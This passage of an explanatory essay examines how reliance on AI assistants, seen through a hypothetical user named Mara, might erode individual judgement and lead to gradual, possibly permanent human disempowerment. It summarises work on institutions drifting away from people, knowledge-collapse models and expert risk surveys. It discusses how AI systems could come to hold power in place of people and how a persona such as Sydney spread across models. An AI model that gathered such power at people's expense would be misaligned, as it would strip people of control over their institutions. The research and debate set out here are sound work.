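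Her fifth year is less clear. Suppose she tried to think about the next decade by herself, got nowhere, and then decided that planning one's own life is overrated. Like the fox with the grapes, she would be belittling something because she couldn't reach it. The comparison holds even though nobody put it out of her reach, since nobody put the grapes out of the fox's reach either.

To tell ordinary taste from sour grapes, we could ask whether the loss of interest or the loss of ability came first. We could also restore the ability and see whether the interest came back. If Mara practised with a good careers counsellor for two months, became competent again and still preferred to take the assistant's advice, her preference would look like ordinary taste. If she now wanted to decide for herself, her earlier indifference might have been sour grapes. The test isn't perfect, because practice can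 create new tastes as well as revive old ones.

### Endorsement on reflection

If people can consent to an arrangement and still lose something by it, we need a way to tell when that has happened. We could ask whether they endorse the arrangement after informed reflection, whether they later regret it, or whether they are really able to stop.

If a person understands what she is giving up and still approves, there is good reason to believe her. But Mara agreed to each step separately and never to the total. A man who lets his neighbour use one more metre of his garden every spring has agreed to every metre, but nobody has asked him whether he would give up the whole garden. Mara could correct this by looking back over all five years and asking herself whether she would accept the whole arrangement.

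Relying on a person's consent works only if she can still judge well. A driver who has had several drinks may sincerely believe he is fit to drive, because alcohol has impaired the judgement he uses to decide. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how prolonged use of an AI system might have a similar effect. Users stop working out their own reasons, putting up with indecision and consulting people who might disagree, yet they may be "entirely satisfied". The paper concludes that surface consent "is not evidence of autonomy", so we should look at how people reached their decisions, including whether they had real alternatives and reasons of their own.

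That conclusion goes too far. It also fits badly with one of the paper's own principles, that AI systems should treat a user's account of her situation as evidence and not as a symptom. Mara's approval is still evidence, but it counts for less if her judgement has weakened.

A critic who assumes that contented users can no longer notice their loss can never be proved wrong, and could say the same about anyone's religion or marriage. The critic needs evidence of Mara's poor judgement beyond her disagreement. For example, researchers could ask her, without the assistant's help, to make the best case against her own way of living, or to find a serious flaw they had planted in some career advice. If she did well and still approved of her life, critics should generally accept her verdict. If she did badly, this wouldn't prove that the assistant had harmed her, but her approval should carry much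 less weight.

Another solution is to rely on what Mara would have said in her first year, before her judgement could have weakened. She might have been appalled at asking a machine what to aim for. But that reaction could have been mistaken, because many eighteen-year-olds would be appalled by the lives they will lead at forty, and they are not always right to be.

### Regret

Regret seems like a better test because people can change their minds after seeing the results, but it can still mislead. People may regret an arrangement only after leaving it, so a survey of those still in it could find little regret. Vasanti's case suggests how much someone's view of her own life can change after she leaves. People also regret good decisions. A man who has given up drinking may miss his evenings in the pub for years. If Mara can no longer picture the life she might have had, she cannot compare it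 with her present one, so the loss itself would make her less likely to regret it.

Studies of AI users provide a little evidence. In Sharma and colleagues' study, some chatbot users regretted sending messages the assistant had written, although users rated potentially disempowering conversations overall more highly than average. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, most people who had wanted their book still wanted it after learning that the researchers had been promoting it to them. This evidence is about messages and a book, whereas Mara's regret, if she ever felt any, would be about years of letting something else decide for her. The daily users who told Beacock and colleagues that AI had increased their sense of agency were still using it.

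Researchers could ask people who relied heavily on an assistant and then gave it up whether they would make the same choices again. They could also ask similar people who kept using it. Even then, those who gave it up might have been less happy with it from the start, and status quo bias might make them prefer whichever way they are living at the time.

### Being able to stop

Mill thought it mattered greatly whether people could leave a community. He disliked Mormon polygamy and thought women accepted it partly because custom had taught them that marriage was the one thing they needed. Yet he didn't think outsiders had any right to suppress it, provided that anyone dissatisfied was free to leave.

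Mara is free to switch her assistant off, but people can be free to leave something and still be unable to manage without it. An emigrant may be allowed to return to her village at any time, but if she has forgotten its language, she can't simply resume her old life there. So we should ask whether Mara could run her life reasonably well without the assistant.

Even this test can give the wrong answer. Someone with type 1 diabetes can't manage without insulin, but insulin gives him more power over his life. He depends on it to pursue aims he already has, whereas Mara might be left without any aims if she lost her assistant. The test can also miss a loss. A woman may be able to leave a job she dislikes but stay for thirty years because leaving never occurs to her.

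Since each test can fail, it would be better to combine them. Mara could put the assistant away for a month every year and make at least one important decision during that time. A month should be long enough for her to get over the initial annoyance. She would find out how well she manages without the assistant and have another way of living to compare with her usual one. At the end of the month, she would have to choose to start using it again, so habit would influence her less than it does when she just keeps using it. Nobody would be interfering with her if she took the break of her own accord.

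If she managed well for a month without the assistant and still went back to it with relief, her critics would have a much weaker case. If she spent that month unable to decide anything, her contentment during the other eleven months would be poor evidence that she had lost nothing.

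## Permanence: how individual dependence could become a lasting loss for humanity

If Mara can't decide anything during her month without the assistant, she can still get help. She has friends who choose their own jobs, and a careers counsellor could help her practise making decisions. She can recover because other people have kept the abilities she has lost, and she would have nobody to ask if everyone had lost them.

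### What makes a loss permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent human disempowerment as a condition in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic means of regaining it. The paper distinguishes this from human extinction and from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, because people could be permanently disempowered while still alive and even prosperous.

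A loss of influence isn't necessarily permanent. People who have delegated a great deal to AI may still have the right to decide, something else to use instead, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Suppose a city lets software run its traffic lights. If the council can vote to replace the software and the city's engineers can still time the lights themselves, the city has lost very little. If the engineers have retired and no other supplier exists, the council can still vote to replace the software but can do little to carry out that decision.

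The RAND model ends in a state where one coalition settles every decision. By the same test, that state would be permanent only if nobody could break up the coalition.

Nobody can observe today that a loss will be permanent. Researchers can only look for signs that the means of recovery are disappearing, and debate whether other means would replace them.

### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in six steps that humanity could reach this condition through small improvements in AI, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

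1. The economy, culture and the state give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. They do this partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike, and partly because they can't function without people's work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
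4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence over one institution makes the others harder to control.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that institutions serve people because they need people. Kulveit and colleagues think this is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

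In the United States, workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. A café serves coffee people like because its customers have money to spend, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Employers have strong reasons to replace workers with AI, which they can copy cheaply and run all night without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. Firms that keep their workers may lose business to competitors that replace them.

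Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In "relative disempowerment", people control a shrinking part of the economy, though shares or government payments may make them richer than ever. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this need helped make states more responsive. They contrast such states with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also find it easier to ignore its citizens. If its army were automated, it might also lose the check on force that comes from soldiers being able to refuse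 an order to fire on a crowd.

This is the best-supported part of the argument because oil states show what can happen when a government needs its people less. But that outcome isn't inevitable. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Customs and ideologies have always needed people to practise them and pass them on, which limits the harm they can do, because a sect that ruins all its members dies out. If AI systems wrote, recommended and responded to most of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human followers.

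Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material ended up in the training data of later AI models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The example shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through human culture, but people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining.

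### Why the usual remedies might fail

People normally use one institution to correct another. If AI took most jobs, for instance, voters could demand that the government tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem from the economy to the state. The government would no longer depend on its citizens' taxes, but they would depend on its payments, so it would have more power over them and less reason to listen to them.

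Limiting AI's influence on society is difficult and can create new risks. A state that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens may gain power over what they read and watch. Giving voters more direct control of the state could leave it more exposed to whatever is shaping their opinions. Companies can use their wealth to influence both law and culture, as tobacco firms did for decades. And a country that limits AI for its people's sake may fall behind countries that don't.

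These are good reasons not to assume that checks and balances will work, but they don't show that the checks will fail. Most pensioners in rich democracies do no paid work and receive money from the state, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those states still need everyone else to work, pay taxes and obey the law, and that this need protects the elections in which pensioners vote. No country has yet tested what would happen if a state needed none of its citizens in these ways.

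The paper admits nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, but it proposes ways to detect it, such as measuring AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Laws could also require human oversight of critical decisions, but companies will try harder to get round such rules the more money they cost.

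### Where private habits come in

Most of this argument would hold even if nobody became less capable. Like the ferryman after the county built the bridge, people could keep all their abilities and still lose their bargaining power. Conversely, millions of people could live like Mara and become less able to run their own lives, yet keep their bargaining power because employers and governments still needed them.

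Individual choices enter the argument at some points. Kulveit and colleagues call it "anticipatory disinvestment" when people and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. If students avoid translation because they think the work will disappear, there will be fewer good translators in ten years, and agencies will have to use AI whether or not it is better. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to turn to AI for company, advice and therapy, because it can offer unlimited patience and affection. People would then experience more of their culture through AI and have less influence over that culture.

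Individual dependence like Mara's may do less to cause a collective loss of influence than to make it last. To regain influence, people would have to notice that they had lost it, picture a different arrangement, agree on it and then run it. A population that had stopped practising these things would do them badly, as Tocqueville feared of citizens who no longer manage their own affairs.

### Good advice and the loss of shared knowledge

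*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI advice helps each person but can eventually destroy the knowledge that everyone depends on.

The model separates general knowledge from knowledge of a person's own situation. Stone Center's research summary *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) uses investing as an example. An investor needs to know how shares differ from government bonds, and also how much risk she can tolerate and when she will need the money. People often learn both kinds of knowledge at once, and the general knowledge they gain can help others.

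The basic model makes four main assumptions:

- Knowledge of one's own situation is useless without general knowledge, as a list of symptoms is to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.
- Learning takes effort. People make that effort for what it tells them about their own situation, and ignore the small contribution it makes to general knowledge.
- AI gives people advice about their own situations but adds nothing to general knowledge.
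- The world keeps changing, so general knowledge goes out of date.

A simplified form of the model's equation shows how the stock of general knowledge changes from one generation to the next:

1/X′ = 1/(X + c) + d

X is the present stock, measured by how precisely people understand the world, and X′ is the next generation's. People add c by learning, and d is how much the world changes.

Suppose X is 2, people add 2, and d is 0.25. Then 1/X′ is 1/4 + 0.25, or 0.5, so the next generation also has a stock of 2. Now suppose people get good AI advice and make less effort, so they add only 0.5. The stock falls to about 1.54. If they kept adding 0.5, it would level off at about 1.19, a serious loss but not a collapse.

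A collapse requires people's contributions to keep falling, and in the model they might. When there is less general knowledge, people can make less use of what they learn about their own situations, so they put less effort into learning it, which reduces general knowledge further. For example, a gardener has less reason to examine her soil if nobody can tell her what different soils are good for.

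Whether knowledge collapses depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. Economists call this the elasticity of effort. With an elasticity of 4, a 10 per cent fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by about 34 per cent. In the basic model, there are three possibilities:

| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | General knowledge survives, but more accurate advice leaves less of it |
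| Above 4 | Below a critical level | It survives only if the stock starts above a certain minimum |
| Above 4 | Above the critical level | It disappears, however large the stock was |

The model predicts that AI will destroy knowledge only if people's effort is very sensitive to its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate this sensitivity for any real group of people. They suggest that it may be lower in medicine, because doctors must complete years of training. Schools that require pupils to learn arithmetic might have a similar effect.

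In the model, the loss can also become permanent. If AI advice has reduced general knowledge but enough remains, suspending the advice makes people learn for themselves again, and general knowledge recovers. Below a certain minimum, suspending the advice doesn't help, because people know too little to make learning worthwhile. Mara can switch off her assistant whenever she likes, but in a society below that minimum, she would still lack the shared knowledge she needs to manage without it.

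### Making advice worse on purpose

In the model, people are best off in the long run with AI advice that is fairly accurate but not too accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who first suspends the advice, if necessary, to let knowledge recover, and then permanently limits its accuracy by adding random errors.

This would be hard to defend. A misdiagnosed patient would not be consoled to hear that the error encouraged other people to study medicine. The policy would also leave little room for mistakes. In a society that shares knowledge extremely well, the model's ideal accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of the level that causes collapse, and that fraction is more than four-fifths whenever the elasticity is above 4. A regulator would have to set accuracy fairly close to the collapse level without knowing exactly what that level was.

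Better sharing of what people learn is a more attractive remedy, because in the model it always makes people better off and makes collapse less likely. The design of AI systems may matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds, in a separate model, that AI systems trained on local or specialised information improve learning, while replacing them with a single global system worsens learning in at least one respect.

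### How far the model fits the real world

Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis "purely theoretical", and some of its assumptions are questionable. AI can help produce general knowledge, such as by finding mathematical proofs that a computer can check. When they add a steady supply of such knowledge to the model, the total no longer falls to zero, although more accurate personal advice still reduces it. The result can also change if AI becomes good enough at collecting and spreading what people discover. And if people could contribute to general knowledge without learning about their own situations, as a paid researcher might, relying on AI would do much less damage.

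Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model treats everyone in a generation as identical and that its generations never overlap. In real life, enthusiasts go on learning when others stop, and old people teach the young. Robbins thinks that including such people would change the main results about when knowledge survives. The objection is serious because a few stubborn experts could preserve a subject. But the model already lets each generation inherit what earlier ones shared, so grandparents would help only if they did more than pass on a fixed stock of knowledge. For example, they might teach the young how to find things out, or keep making discoveries of their own.

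There is some evidence that individuals' use of AI affects shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, after people began asking AI instead. Another study found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT was a good substitute. These declines are real, but fewer contributions don't necessarily mean less knowledge. Many of the missing questions may already have had answers, and programmers may be sharing discoveries elsewhere.

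The evidence therefore weakens at each step from Mara to humanity. Experiments show that people who use AI can do worse soon afterwards when they work without it, though the evidence on lasting loss is mixed. A few studies show people contributing less to shared resources. No study shows a society losing its ability to govern itself in this way, let alone being unable to recover it, so the claim of permanence is conjecture supported by theory and historical comparisons.

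### What experts expect

When data are scarce, researchers sometimes ask experts for estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own ratings. The survey covered 24 risks, including "loss of human agency and autonomy", and experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about.

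Experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Loss of agency and autonomy was not among the five risks with the highest average severity if things carried on as usual. With precautions, the experts put the chance at 5 per cent or more for every risk and above 10 per cent for only five. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its estimate was between 5 and 10 per cent.

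The experts were more worried about power concentrating in a few hands. They gave this an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if things carried on as usual, and 11 per cent with precautions. A separate category, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, is close to Mara's case. The experts ranked it only twentieth for severity, but it came eighth when they could each name their three greatest concerns from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what worried the experts.

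These figures don't measure how likely a permanent loss is. A "catastrophe" could mean over a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, and the world has recovered from worse. Five years is also a short time for a gradual process, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may suit sudden disasters better than slow social change. Experts on a particular danger may also overestimate it. The panel mostly agreed that typical harms would be moderate but differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe.

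### People may still want other people

One objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that human workers will keep earning money if enough people still want to pay for human work. Parents may want a human teacher for their child even if a machine explains fractions better, and audiences may prefer a human violinist.

However, they might keep their jobs without keeping much power. If a country's violinists go on strike, the government loses some concerts but still has electricity and an army. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possibility to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

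If institutions depended on human judgement, it would give people more power than human music would. A court that can't convict anyone without a human jury still needs citizens, and so does an army that can't fire without human consent. Such rules could protect people's influence, but only if people used their own judgement. If jurors asked an AI assistant how to vote, the court would still need their votes but would no longer depend on their thinking.

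People could also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough and cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is a fair reason to worry about losing relative power, but less of a reason to worry about survival, since many aristocratic families remained very comfortable.

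### Some people may hold the power

A second objection is that power will stay with humans. A few executives, officials or generals may control the AI systems, and the danger would then be domination by those people. The experts' ratings fit this view. If it is right, nearly everyone alive will lose their influence, even though humanity as a whole will not.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that power may become concentrated, but think much of it could still pass to AI systems. The head of a company may own its AI and still be unable to follow the thousands of decisions it makes each minute. If she insists on checking them, a less careful competitor may drive her out of business. If she doesn't check them, she would resemble the Central Committee in Forster's story, which announces changes it did not cause.

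The two outcomes might feel much the same to most people, but they call for different remedies. Competition law and limits on government power could help against a small group of rulers, but would do little if the rulers themselves had stopped making the decisions. The chances of recovery also differ. Rulers can quarrel, die or change their minds, and some have given up power under pressure. They are less likely to give it up if, unlike La Boétie's tyrant, they don't need their subjects.

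### Recovering what people have lost

AI might also help people recover. The Harvard physics students learned more from a well-designed AI tutor than in class, so a similar tutor could presumably help Mara practise making decisions. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI "delegates" to represent people's interests in a world that moves too fast for them to follow.

This makes a permanent loss of skill less likely, provided that people want the skill back and the AI's owners let it teach them. It helps less with lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system obey its designers is not enough to protect people's influence, because a company's AI can do what the company wants and still replace the company's workers. An AI delegate could also defend a person's interests well and still leave her dependent on it to understand what it had agreed to.

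The most hopeful reply is that children don't inherit their parents' bad habits. Every generation starts out unable to read, plan or govern, and has to learn. Even if Mara never recovers her judgement, her niece can develop her own. No loss of individual skill is permanent in the way extinction is, and a society with good records could revive many abilities after decades of neglect. The experienced doctors in Norway performed about as well after giving up AI as they had before using it, which slightly supports the idea that people can return to relying on themselves.

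Records can explain how to chair a tense meeting or comfort a grieving friend, but people learn these things mainly by watching others and trying for themselves. Mara's niece would need adults who still did these things and a reason to make the effort herself. A society could improve its chances of keeping such skills by having some people in each field keep practising without AI and teach others.

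Relearning would restore people's abilities but not, by itself, their bargaining power. If the niece grew up to be a shrewd and independent citizen in a country whose government no longer needed her taxes, work or consent, she would understand her position better than her aunt did but might have no more power to change it.
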